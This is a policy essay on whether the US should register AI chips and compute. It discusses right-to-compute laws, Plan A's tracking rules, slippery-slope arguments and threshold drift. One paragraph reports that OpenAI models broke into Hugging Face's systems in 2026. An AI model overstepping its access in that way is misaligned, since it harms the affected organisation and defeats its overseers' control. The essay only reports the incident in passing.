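The owner would have to show that the order restricts ownership or use. The ban on running unregistered chips plainly does, since the Act covers any rule, condition or permit that restricts a resource's "common or intended use". The case would be less clear if the agency dropped the ban and kept only a duty to file, backed by a small fine. The agency could say that every chip runs as before, and the owner could answer that a condition on keeping property is a restriction. The Act, whose supporters mainly wanted to stop permits, does not settle this and may not cover a simple register.

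If the court did apply the test, the agency would need a compelling interest. Reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe is not among the Act's examples, so the agency would need evidence that the danger was real and that a list of chips would reduce it. Stopping smuggling to China would be an awkward reason for a state to give, because the federal government runs export controls. The agency might do better to argue that it must know which sites could run a dangerous model in an emergency.

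The agency would also have to explain why no milder measure would work. The owner could point out that power companies already know which customers draw enough electricity for thousands of chips, and that manufacturers keep sales records. The agency could reply that neither source shows who is renting the machines, but then it should probably ask cloud companies about their customers. The register would also have to be narrow, because listing a university researcher who owns one chip would be hard to defend. An order limited to sites with thousands of chips, with confidential entries and a date for deleting them, would have a much better chance.

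Montana's legislature could avoid most of the Right to Compute Act's limits by creating a register and exempting it from the Act in the same bill, because one ordinary statute cannot stop a later legislature from passing another. The Act does declare that the state constitution's protections for property and expression include a right to use computers. That right would bind the legislature too if Montana's courts agreed, but they do not have to accept the legislature's reading of the constitution. The Act therefore restrains state agencies, counties and cities more reliably than it restrains legislators, and Appleseed AI is too optimistic in treating it as firmly requiring legislators to justify restrictions with evidence.

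A state right-to-compute law cannot restrain Congress. The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, and Montana's Act applies only to state and local bodies and disclaims any power to override federal laws. If Congress told the Bureau of Industry and Security to run a chip register, a chip owner in Billings would have to file. Montana could refuse to lend its officials, but the Bureau would not need them. The owner could still sue under the US Constitution, but would face the difficulties already described. Since the main designs for chip registers are federal or international, right-to-compute laws offer little direct protection against them. They are more likely to affect state rules on models or local rules on data centres.

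### New Hampshire, Ohio and South Carolina

On 11 August 2025 the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a free-market association of state legislators that also admits businesses, adopted a model Right to Compute Act that repeats Montana's test. *State AI Policy Toolkit* (Morabito, 2026) promotes the model act for ALEC and lists mandatory licensing of language-model developers among the proposals that worry the group.

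New Hampshire considered two measures. The stronger was a constitutional amendment, which would have bound the legislature as well as state agencies. Its text, in LegiScan's *Relating to the right to compute*, states that the right to use computation resources "shall not be infringed", a phrase from the Second Amendment. The state House rejected it by voice vote on 7 January 2026. An ordinary bill, HB 1124, got further, winning 15–0 approval from a House committee and passing the full House on 11 March. It did not become law because the Senate sent it for "interim study" on 14 May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026).

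The bill's supporters included ALEC, NetChoice and the Abundance Institute. Keith Ammon, one of the sponsors, had an AI tool give audio testimony to the House committee. But Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026), a tracking page from a New Hampshire advocacy group, counts 96 submissions against the bill, 11 in favour and one neutral. The count does not show who the opponents were or why they objected, and they did not sway the House committee.

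In Ohio, Representatives Tex Fischer and Steve Demetriou introduced HB 392, the *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, in July 2025. A House committee approved an amended version in June 2026, after five hearings. By late November the bill had not reached a Senate committee, and it will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the session ends at the turn of the year. The bill is more explicit than Montana's law about whom it binds, since it restricts state agencies and local governments and specifies that "state agency" does not include the legislature.

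The witness list in the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* shows who cared enough to turn up. Besides the two sponsors, six people spoke for the bill:

- Taylor Barkley, Abundance Institute
- Greg Lawson, Buckeye Institute
- Justin Barnes, Ohio Chamber of Commerce
- Hannah Kubbins, Americans for Prosperity
- Alan Smith, R Street Institute
- David McGarry, Taxpayers Protection Alliance

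Helena Volzer of the Alliance for the Great Lakes, an environmental group, was the only listed opponent of the bill. Witnesses from the Reason Foundation, the American Consumer Institute and a university cybersecurity centre appeared as "interested parties". The Reason Foundation liked the bill but wanted two changes (*Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute*, 2025). No chip maker or open-source organisation testified under its own name. On this evidence, the right to compute is backed mostly by free-market think tanks and business groups, which have not yet recruited many of the other opponents of registration.

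Representatives Brandon Guffey, Tommy Pope and Melissa Oremus sponsored South Carolina's bill, H. 4657, and the Palmetto Promise Institute, a local think tank, campaigned for it. It was still at its introductory stage in June 2026, according to LegiPlex's *South Carolina House Bill H4657* (2026). The legislature's two-year session has since ended, so the sponsors would have to refile the bill in 2027.

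### Do the laws mainly protect data-centre owners?

Critics think these laws are less about home servers than about the data centres that technology companies are building. Leslie Zellers, a lawyer with the Local Solutions Support Center, which opposes state efforts to override local governments, calls the bills "a coordinated effort by special interests" in Truthout's *As Cities Try to Regulate Data Centers*. Her organisation describes the bills in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia as copies of ALEC's model. Ohio's bill came a month before ALEC adopted the model, so that description cannot be quite right for Ohio, although the bill's drafters may have seen an early version or borrowed from Montana.

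The companies have something to gain. They own far more computing equipment than any household, and the politics of data centres has turned against them. By the end of July, states had enacted 47 bills or resolutions on data centres in their 2026 sessions, according to Tech Policy Press' *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (2026). Sixteen imposed new regulations and nine cut back existing incentives.

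Supporters deny that the laws give these companies special treatment. ALEC Action, ALEC's lobbying affiliate, told state senators in a letter, *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026), that the bill expressly allows governments to deal with nuisances from data centres. Chinault's *Testimony in Support of HB 1124*, given for the Abundance Institute, made the familiar argument that limits on computing hurt small firms and students first.

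The exception for nuisances is narrower than it sounds, because a nuisance in common law is usually something like noise or fumes that interferes with the neighbours' use of their land. Higher electricity bills would not normally count, so a town that wanted to pause construction because of them would have to pass the full test. Chinault's point about small firms is fair when a rule applies to everyone, but a limit on 100-megawatt sites would not burden a student. He also told the committee that HB 1124 would prevent bans based solely on scale or energy use. Nobody is proposing to ban a family's server over its electricity use, so that protection would mostly help large operators.

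Sponsors could answer much of this criticism by protecting only individuals and small organisations. Neither Montana's law nor Ohio's bill has such a limit. A law with this limit could still stop state agencies from listing the owners of home servers, while allowing the agencies to register data centres.

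## The argument for registration and who makes it

Supporters of a register are mostly interested in data centres. They argue that a government needs to know who holds large amounts of compute before it can respond to a dangerous AI system, enforce its export rules or trust an agreement with a rival. This argument has support on both the left and the right, although many groups that want stricter AI rules have never asked for a register.

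### What a government would do with the list

Suppose thieves copy a dangerous model, and officials have a few hours to find where it could be running on a large scale. A register would let the officials call every site with enough chips. Without one, they would have to piece together a list of those sites from sales records, electricity bills and cloud companies' customer files.

Officials also know little about the models. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. *AI Leaders Letter on OpenAI Hugging Face Incident* (2026), published afterward by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the government had only "a limited view" of what the most capable models can do. The signatories wanted an investigation with independent auditors but did not ask for a register. A list of chips would not have revealed the break-in, which became known because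 OpenAI reported it.

Export enforcement provides a more direct argument for registration. Cheng expected a chip register enforced worldwide to reduce smuggling almost immediately. If a chip turned up in the wrong country, investigators could start with its last registered owner. But a company that cannot buy chips can rent them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access through the cloud "a path of least resistance" for buyers under export restrictions. A register of owners would list only the cloud company, so the government would also need to require that company to check its customers.

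In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Nick Marsh argues for a registry as preparation for a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. Such a deal could fail if either country suspected the other of hiding chips or of using declared chips for forbidden training. A registry that recorded the owner and location of every chip above a certain speed would help with hidden chips. For declared chips, Marsh proposes equipment that would let a data centre run approved models but not train new ones.

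Marsh would start soon, because there are more chips to find every year and China is making more of its own. He thinks intelligence agencies could locate much of the world's compute without foreign help. For compute inside the United States, he suggests using Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a detailed scenario of such a deal. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the team estimated that, with chip tracking in place, a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. They gave it about a 10 per cent chance of building an AI that outperforms top human experts before 2040 without anyone noticing. By their estimates, politics is a bigger danger to the deal than hidden chips, because the deal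 itself has around a 50 per cent chance of collapsing or badly weakening by 2040.

### The comparison with controlled medicines

Some critics called Plan A's chip rules a "global panopticon". The blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on the plan, answered them in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). He compared the rules to those that already govern medicines such as Xanax and Adderall.

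Under American law, manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies that handle controlled drugs must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), but patients don't have to. Manufacturers must let inspectors in. Distributors and pharmacies must keep the drugs secure, record what comes in and goes out, and report thefts. Distributors must also flag suspicious orders. When a pharmacy fills a prescription, it enters the sale in a state database that doctors can consult.

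Plan A would treat chips in much the same way. Factories, corporate buyers and data centres would all register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres would have to guard against hackers, as pharmacies guard against burglars. Data centres that train models would also publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they were running the code they claimed to run.

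Alexander expects the rules to raise chip prices by a few per cent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30 per cent a year. Controlled medicines have not become expensive either. A month's supply of Xanax, for example, costs $14. He admits that the drug rules are a nuisance for doctors and patients, who put up with extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages.

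The charge of dystopia, though, concerns how enforcement would affect people outside the industry. Banning cocaine led to no-knock raids and street searches, but regulating Xanax factories did not, because the government already knew which companies to regulate. Alexander thinks chip factories would be even easier to regulate, since there are fewer of them and they belong to bigger companies. He guesses that the chip industry would go from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance to the 95th, with the industry itself bearing most of the added burden.

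The comparison with drug registration is a good answer to people who think registers and inspections must end in dictatorship, but it is less convincing as a defence of everything in Plan A. The DEA can refuse or revoke a registration, so a drug "registration" is in effect a licence, which is what many critics of AI registration fear. Plan A would also eventually put software on the chips that lets either the United States or China halt the chips' work, and the drug rules have no equivalent.

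Good records do not guarantee good enforcement. Between 2006 and 2012, drug companies reported to the DEA that they had shipped about 76 billion opioid painkillers, yet the overdose epidemic continued. The drug rules intrude more on privacy than a chip register would, because prescription databases list patients by name, while a chip register would mostly list companies.

Alexander also points out that in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chip sellers to vet their customers and certify their security. As far as he knows, none of Plan A's critics objected. But those rules were conditions for selling certain chips to China, so someone could consistently accept them and still oppose a register of American owners.

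### Home servers and future chips

Many of the commenters on Alexander's essay worried about their own computers. One had built a home machine from old server parts and expected today's data-centre chips to become affordable in the same way. This commenter would accept rules only for hardware too powerful to run at home, with a threshold that rose as technology improved.

Alexander has a good answer for today's machines. No ordinary laptop contains a chip as expensive as an H100, and Plan A estimates that training a single frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. The longer term is less reassuring. Plan A suggests that if consumer hardware production were on course to double, which on present trends would happen in the mid-2030s, governments might have to cap production or make manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that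 they cannot train AI.

Several commenters objected more to the chip redesign than to the register. Training an AI and rendering game graphics use much of the same arithmetic, so they doubted that a chip could block one without slowing the other or monitoring its owner. Others replied that AI chips are already specialised enough to tell apart from other chips, and that laws often draw arbitrary lines. One cited US food rules, which allow apple butter to contain an average of three rodent hairs per 100 grams but not four.

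A sceptic answered that nobody makes money by adding rodent hairs, whereas a chip maker could profit from a design just below the threshold. Nvidia did this in 2022 when it introduced the A800, a version of its A100 chip made to stay within American limits on exports to China. Regulators would probably have to revise any definition of an AI chip every few years, and opponents of registration could contest each revision.

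### Conservatives who want AI tested

In May 2026 more than 60 allies of President Trump signed a letter urging him to control the most powerful AI models (Axios, *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*, 2026). The conservative campaign group Humans First organised the letter. The signatories included Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, about three dozen church leaders (WCBM, *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*), and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for AI regulation for years (The Decoder, *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*).

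The letter called for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous models before companies deploy them. Such a licence would be much stricter than a register, but it would not require anyone to declare their chips. Axios found that even the officials who supported testing had backed away from government approval. In October, Humans First published a broader platform that included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*).

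Humans First launched in March 2026 with a left wing and a right wing. The Center for AI Safety, a research and lobbying non-profit, helped set it up and lent it money, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. The group became purely conservative in April under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Kremer argued that activists lose their followers' trust if they have formal ties to the other side.

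Some conservatives and technology investors call Humans First a front for AI-safety donors. Transformer has a stake in that argument, since its main funder has also given the Center for AI Safety more than $10 million. But its reporter found more than 30 people protesting against a New Jersey data centre in wildfire smoke and heavy rain, and most of those interviewed knew little about Humans First beyond its name. The group's start-up money came from the AI-safety movement, but these protesters came to stop a data centre, which a register would not do.

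The Alliance for a Better Future, which also launched in March 2026, focuses on children. Its members include the Heritage Foundation and the Institute for Family Studies, and it planned to spend at least $10 million in its first year, according to Mitchell (2026), a reporter for the conservative Daily Signal. *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026), the alliance's launch announcement, featured parents of children harmed by chatbots.

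The alliance wants safeguards and legal liability for AI companies, neither of which requires a list of chips or models. But Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) reported that its chief executive, Janet Kelly, also accused technology companies of trying to eliminate state protections. If the alliance keeps Congress from overriding state AI laws, it will also help preserve filing requirements such as New York's, even though it did not campaign for them.

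### What AI-safety organisations ask for

The AI-safety organisations also differ in what they want. ARI wants the government to review models before deployment. Its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommended using the expertise of CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, until Congress creates a dedicated agency. The Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice campaigned for licensing in *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023).

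The campaign arm of the Center for AI Safety focuses on chip smuggling. It argues that the United States leads China in AI because it has 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, against China's 15 per cent. Some conservative groups also support tracking exported chips, and Trump's AI plan of July 2025 recommended location verification, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *AI Plan Seeks to Boost Exports, Strengthen Export Controls*. A full account of who holds the chips is a central demand of only a few proposals, including Marsh's, Plan A and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Counting every group that favours AI safety as a supporter of registration would therefore overestimate its support.

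### What the polls measured

Polls are mostly about AI in general rather than registration. In an AP-NORC Center poll of US adults published in October 2026, 64 per cent thought AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to make sure that AI stays under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. Respondents could call several goals important without choosing between them.

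Democrats and Republicans differ little in their views on AI. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 adults in June 2025, 51 per cent of Democrats and 50 per cent of Republicans said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Respondents could also say they were more excited than concerned, or equally both. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that 82 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans wanted regulatory guardrails, as Transformer reported.

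The Alliance for a Better Future launched with its own poll, conducted by OnMessage Public Strategies, in which 81 per cent of voters supported government guardrails "to protect consumers and children". The result comes from an advocacy group, and few people will tell a pollster that they oppose protecting children. Support might well be lower if voters were asked about a register and told who would have to file and what it would cost.

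### Why a large majority can lose

Suppose 300,000 people vote in a congressional district and 80 per cent of them favour a chip register, but only 1 per cent of those supporters, or 2,400 people, would change their vote over it. Five per cent of voters oppose the register, but they care much more, and a fifth of them, or 3,000 people, would change their vote. A representative who only wants to be re-elected should side with the opponents.

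Opponents of registration push harder than supporters because the costs fall on companies, while the benefits are spread across the public. A register might make everyone slightly safer, but nobody would notice the disaster it prevented. A company that had to file would notice the cost every year and could pay a lobbyist to follow the bill through committee. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, planned to start with campaigns in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, according to Fortune (2025).

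Supporters of regulation also lack a clear party to reward with their votes. Ortutay and Sanders reported that 67 per cent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, yet few thought that either party had an advantage on the issue. This could change quickly after a serious accident, which would give many more people a reason to base their vote on AI. Marsh's plan to build a registry early is partly a bet that federal policymakers will want one at short notice.

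### What supporters concede

Supporters accept some of the critics' case. Marsh shares the worry that AI could concentrate power, but he thinks much of the danger comes from laboratory leaders acting in secret, and he wants a joint committee of Congress to investigate what the laboratories are doing. He also concedes that a government with more AI expertise might use that expertise to take control of the industry, though he considers this a minor risk.

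Alexander accepts that Plan A would cost some freedom, mainly because it would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030. In return, companies would have to publish the research behind their models, so that any company with enough compute could build something comparable. He fears that a less idealistic government would adopt the ban without the publication requirement.

Plan A would make basic facts about companies' large training runs public, but it calls for "zero data retention" in consumer AI, which means companies would not keep their customers' conversations. Alexander notes that this would give users more privacy than they have now, since OpenAI staff already review some alarming chats and debate whether to tell the police. Location verification can also be discreet, since it only needs to show roughly where a chip is.

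At least one critic of AI licensing now partly agrees with the supporters. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* accepts that restrictions on hardware are by far the easiest to impose without overriding individual rights, and that a limit measured in FLOP can apply to every company equally. It mainly objects to controls on software and on what researchers may publish.

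## Whether a narrow register spreads to other people and uses

People who agree that a government should know about today's largest data centres can still disagree about a register because they expect it to change in different ways. Supporters mostly expect it to keep listing only large sites. Opponents expect later officials to add smaller owners, use the records for other purposes, or restrict what listed owners may do. None of these fears can be proven in advance, but some are much better grounded than others.

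### How one law makes the next one easier

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003) uses "slippery slope" for any case where a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that other people will make a decision you oppose. His main example is gun registration followed by confiscation. He argues that a clear line between the two doesn't remove the risk, because other voters may not want to stop there.

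Registration can lead to stricter rules by making them cheaper. Volokh illustrates this with street cameras, but his numbers also work for chips. Suppose 20 per cent of voters want no register, 20 per cent want one for data centres only, and 60 per cent want one that covers home machines too. Suppose also that 30 per cent of each group of supporters would vote against building any register because of the expense. A full register would get 42 per cent of the vote and fail, while a data-centre register would pass with 56 per cent because it would draw votes from both groups. Once the government has paid for the office and the software, nobody has a reason to object to the expense, and the full register passes with 60 per cent, a result that the voters who wanted only data centres opposed but helped to bring about.

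The example depends on the next step taking almost no extra effort. Listing households would take a lot, since officials would have to find millions of gaming computers that aren't in the data-centre register. Capping what the listed data centres may do would be much easier, because officials would already know where to send the order. A register that makes further regulation easier is therefore a bigger threat to the operator of a large site than to someone with a home server.

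A register can also make a later ban legally easier to enforce. American police cannot search every house for a banned object, but Volokh suggests a judge might treat an entry in a register as good enough reason to search the registered owner's home. If Congress later banned a type of chip, entries in a chip register could help justify searches in the same way.

Some people dislike a law but object even more when others break it. If many owners ignored a chip register, these people might vote for inspections they would have rejected at the start. But weak compliance doesn't always lead to a crackdown. For example, officials tolerated widespread breaches of the reporting rules for clinical trials.

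Laws can also change what people find acceptable. Few voters have time to study computing power, so they may reasonably assume that if Congress made companies register their chips, it had good reasons. Volokh expects this effect to be strongest when the subject is complicated and few people already feel strongly about it, as with chip registration. How far registration spreads then depends largely on which reasons people remember. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, another legal study, stresses that slippery slopes in law involve justifications as well as actions. Voters would have reason to add laptops if they remembered only that the government should know who owns powerful computers, but not if they remembered that data centres had to register because they could train dangerous models.

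A law may shrink the group that would resist the next one. Volokh imagines a population split evenly between gun owners and non-owners. Eighty per cent of owners and 25 per cent of non-owners oppose a handgun ban, so it fails with 52.5 per cent against it. Then a rule requiring costly safety classes deters new buyers, and owners fall to 40 per cent of the population. Now 53 per cent favour the ban, although neither group has changed its views. A register that discouraged hobbyists from buying AI chips could have a similar effect. A register covering only data centres would not reduce the number of hobbyists, but it would create an office whose staff had an interest in expanding their work.

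Some steps are too small for most people to notice. A tracking rule might begin with exported chips, as the Chip Security Act would, and then extend to domestic sites with at least 10,000 chips, then 1,000, then 100. Each change would affect few owners, newspapers would lose interest after the first, and anyone who fought the latest change might look petty. Someone who would have campaigned against a 100-chip limit at the start might never hear about it.

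Volokh thought gun registration could lead to confiscation in only two "fairly plausible" ways, by making confiscation easier in practice and by making it easier legally. The practical route looks like the main risk for chips too. But small steps may matter more for chips than for guns, because chips have no equivalent of the millions of gun owners who follow gun legislation closely.

Voters who can't assess these risks can instead ask whether a proposal's sponsors want to go further. Volokh considers this rational, if a little impolite. Opponents of a chip register could point to Cheng and Marsh, who both value one partly as preparation for stricter controls. That is a good reason to expect further proposals, but it is little help in predicting whether they would pass.

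### The Social Security number

Critics of government databases call the spread of a system beyond its original purpose "function creep". Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as a hard-to-notice change in a data system's proper activity that transforms the system and is therefore open to dispute.

The American Social Security number is a well-documented case of a narrow register spreading to other uses. The government created it in 1936 solely to track workers' earnings so that it could calculate their benefits, according to *The Story of the Social Security Number* (2009). In 1943 President Roosevelt ordered federal agencies to use it whenever they set up a new system of permanent account numbers for individuals. The order had little effect for the next 18 years because agencies had no real incentive to change their records, according to the Social Security Administration's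 *Report to Congress on Options for Enhancing the Social Security Card*.

Computers changed that by making it convenient to identify each person by a single number. The Civil Service Commission adopted the Social Security number in 1961, and the tax authorities did so in 1962. In 1970, Congress required banks to collect it from customers. Over the next 26 years, Congress extended the number to many other uses, including food stamps, school lunches, blood donors and marriage licences.

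In 1971 a Social Security task force recommended doing nothing to promote the Social Security number as an identifier, and in 1973 a report from the agency's parent department concluded that the number was unsuitable for that purpose. In 1999 Congress repealed a requirement to put the number on driving licences, and in 2008 President Bush made its use in new federal systems optional. But by then nearly every legal resident had a number, and businesses were generally free to ask for it.

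Opponents of a chip register can fairly point out that the Social Security number was created for one purpose and acquired dozens of others. But many of those extensions required a vote in Congress, so critics had repeated chances to object. The number also spread because almost everyone had one and other agencies needed to tell people apart. A chip's serial number identifies only a chip, so it wouldn't serve that purpose. The more likely second users of a chip register are tax assessors valuing equipment, electricity regulators planning for demand, and copyright owners trying to find out who trained a model, all of whom are a greater concern for companies than for hobbyists.

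### A threshold that stands still

A register can cover new people without anyone deciding to widen it. Suppose a law covers every chip above a fixed speed, set at eight times that of the best gaming card on sale. If gaming cards double in speed every 2.5 years, they will reach the threshold after three doublings, or 7.5 years. Anyone who buys the best card will then have to register it, unless somebody has raised the threshold.

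Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, measured a slightly faster rate, with AI hardware performance growing by 36 per cent a year and doubling every 2.3 years. At that rate the cards would reach the threshold in 6.9 years, although gaming cards may improve faster or slower than AI hardware in general. The starting gap could also be much smaller. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, Nvidia's H100 was only about three times as fast as the RTX 4090, a gaming card from the same year. If legislators had set the threshold at the H100's speed, gaming cards improving at Epoch's rate would have reached it in about 3.6 years.

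Thresholds for training runs can go out of date just as quickly, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned. AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If that continued for a little over eight years, the cost of a training run at New York's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would fall from about $140 million to $5 million, which some start-ups could afford.

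The US government has faced this problem before, with its export controls on computers. In 1992 any computer faster than 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) needed an export licence, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2003). By 2001 most new desktop computers ran at 2,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, so the 1992 rule would have covered them. But officials kept raising the threshold, and by 2002 a sale to China, India or Russia needed a licence only above 190,000 MTOPS, nearly a thousand times the 1992 figure.

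The computer industry had pushed for these increases because it feared losing sales to foreign competitors. Nvidia would have a similar reason to keep gaming cards off a chip register, so hobbyists might benefit from its lobbying without paying for it. Congress was less accommodating, and in 1997 it passed a law requiring exporters to give notice before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to countries such as China. The president could raise that threshold only after justifying the change in a report to Congress and waiting six months.

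In January 2001 President Clinton said that he favoured ending the controls but that the 1997 law required him to keep them. A year later the government had a backlog of about 700 inspections, including some for computers no longer advanced enough to control. Some critics thought the thresholds were rising too easily. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, called for a more thorough analysis to justify raising the threshold to 190,000.

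AI regulators might have a reason to let a threshold go out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models that run on a gaming card are a year or less behind the most capable models. A register meant to find large training runs can leave out these cards. But if officials came to worry more about people running dangerous models at home, they might decide to include them.

### What an exemption is worth

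People outside the register have to decide whether these risks are worth fighting. Suppose an association of hobbyists puts the harm of having to register home machines at 100 units and the burden of campaigning against a data-centre register at 5. If it thinks the register has a 10 per cent chance of spreading to home machines, its expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10 units, which is more than 5, so it joins the opposition. If the sponsor then exempts home machines, and the association believes this cuts the probability to 2 per cent, the expected loss falls to 2 units, which is less than the burden of campaigning, so the association no longer has a reason to campaign.

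The exemption prevents a campaign only if the association trusts it to last. The association might see an even chance that a later legislature will repeal it, which would return the risk to 10 per cent. The overall risk would then be 6 per cent, halfway between 2 and 10, and the expected loss would be 6, so the association would still campaign.

This calculation can exaggerate the case for joining. The association should count only the risk the register adds. If there was already a 7 per cent chance that Congress would make people register home machines, the data-centre register adds just 3 percentage points, worth 3 units, which is less than the campaign's cost of 5. The campaign might also fail. Even if the register added the full 10 points, a campaign with only a 40 per cent chance of stopping it would save 4 units on average, still less than its cost.

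Very large losses distort the calculation in a different way. Someone who sees a list of computers as a step towards tyranny might put the loss at 10,000 units, so that even a probability of one in a thousand would justify a campaign. But the same reasoning would justify opposing every register, including land registers and car registration, since a tyrant could use those too, so it is little help in deciding whether to oppose this one.

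### Chau, Thierer and the replies to them

Brian Chau, a writer who opposes most AI regulation, thinks a state rarely demands careful records of something and then leaves it alone. In *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, he predicts that any state wanting to know everything about a field will "inevitably" want total control of it. He notes that *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* discusses both a chip registry and a government "compute reserve" that could buy most or all of the most advanced chips. Chau would accept a neutral cap on compute as the best compromise in theory, but he expects special interests to prevent one.

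It is fair to ask what else the advocates of a register have in mind, but the survey raised the reserve as a possibility, and a researcher's list of options is weak evidence of what Congress would pass. "Inevitably" is also too strong, because the federal register of companies that handle controlled medicines still leaves out patients, and the computer export rules covered a shrinking share of machines. "Rarely" may be right, but to show that, Chau would have to count the registers that stayed narrow as well as those that spread, and the narrow ones are easy to overlook because they seldom cause a scandal.

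Adam Thierer worries more about enforcement. According to TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, he has pointed to the "Orwellian" surveillance the government would need to stop people from training advanced models without permission. He also doubts that China would follow the same rules. In a post, he warned of an "all-out war on computation". He thinks policymakers may be replacing a hypothetical danger from AI with a real one, authoritarian control over computing.

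Thierer was objecting to permits, which a government can enforce only by looking for everyone who trains a model without one. A register of large sites requires it to find only those sites. His objection would become stronger if dangerous models became cheap enough to train outside them, a problem Kapoor and Narayanan raised. Epoch AI finds that the compute used for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so the most advanced training will probably stay in data centres for some time. But older models are cheaper to match, and some may already be dangerous.

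An opponent of a narrow register makes a sound slippery-slope argument by explaining what the register would make easier and whose votes would change as a result. An opponent who can't identify those voters has shown only that a wider register is possible. Volokh shows why the votes matter. Suppose 30 per cent of voters want no register, 40 per cent want one that covers only data centres, and 30 per cent want one that covers every machine. The middle group can join the last group to create a narrow register, then join the first group to stop it from growing. The register will spread only if some voters change their minds, or if some who wanted no register prefer a full one to a partial one.

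Blocking a narrow register is also risky. Volokh accepts that defeating a modest law sometimes makes a harsher one more likely, because the defeat angers people who want something done. If a serious AI accident happened when there was no register, Congress might hurriedly write a much broader law.

### Legal limits on widening

A legislature can write limits into a register, but a later legislature can usually repeal them. The limits may still be worth having. Volokh points out that people sometimes reject a law they like because they fear the law that might follow it, so a believable limit can help supporters as much as opponents.

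If a statute sets the threshold, an agency cannot lower it alone. The EU's AI Act gives less protection, since it lets the Commission amend the 10²⁵ threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object. But a number fixed in a statute may go out of date, as the 1997 computer rule did. Legislators could define the threshold as a multiple of the speed of the fastest consumer graphics card on sale, so that it rises automatically as cards improve. Supporters of registration might resist that, because a chip does not become less dangerous when consumer cards catch up with it.

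A sunset clause makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it. Delay then helps the law's opponents, whereas it normally keeps existing rules in place. But legislatures often renew such laws. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a power to demand business records, was due to expire in 2005, but Congress extended it repeatedly before letting it lapse in 2020. A sunset clause for a chip register would also need to require deletion of the records, or the government could keep them after the law expires.

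Bans on secondary use stop other agencies from using the data, and their strength depends on their wording. In 1936 the Census Bureau declined to help register workers for Social Security, citing its promise to use census answers only for statistics and the legal limits on sharing its data. But Congress suspended those limits in 1942, during the war, and the Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area.

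The Privacy Act of 1974 took a weaker approach to Social Security numbers. According to the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, an agency that asks for one must say whether the person has to provide it, under what authority, and how the agency will use it. Two years later, Congress authorised states to require the number for taxes and driving licences. The Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Number* found no single federal law that comprehensively regulated the number's collection and confidentiality.

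A constitutional right binds a later legislature best, because ordinary legislation cannot remove it. Volokh argues that a limited right to own guns could make some owners more willing to accept registration, since they would have less reason to fear a ban. The Supreme Court recognised such a right in 2008 by five votes to four, but Volokh notes in *Slippery Slope June* that a later court might overrule the decision. By the same logic, a constitutional right to own a home computer might make a data-centre register easier to pass, though the groups promoting a right to compute would probably not welcome that effect.

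The government could also make a register hard to widen. Volokh suggests that a city worried about face recognition could buy street cameras that don't work with it. Similarly, a chip register could record only each site's operator and total computing power, leaving out serial numbers and the names of customers who rent the machines. A later Congress could still order a fuller list, but officials would have to collect it from scratch. Leaving out those details would also make the register much less useful for tracing smuggled chips.

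## How groups with unrelated aims combine to block a register

Supporters of a bill to create a chip register have to agree on who must file, what they must file, who may read the filings and what the penalties are. With three options for each decision, they have to settle on one of 81 possible registers. Opponents don't need to agree on these details to work together. A chip maker may worry about foreign customers and a privacy group about police searches, but both get what they want if the bill fails.

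### Money, principles and vetoes

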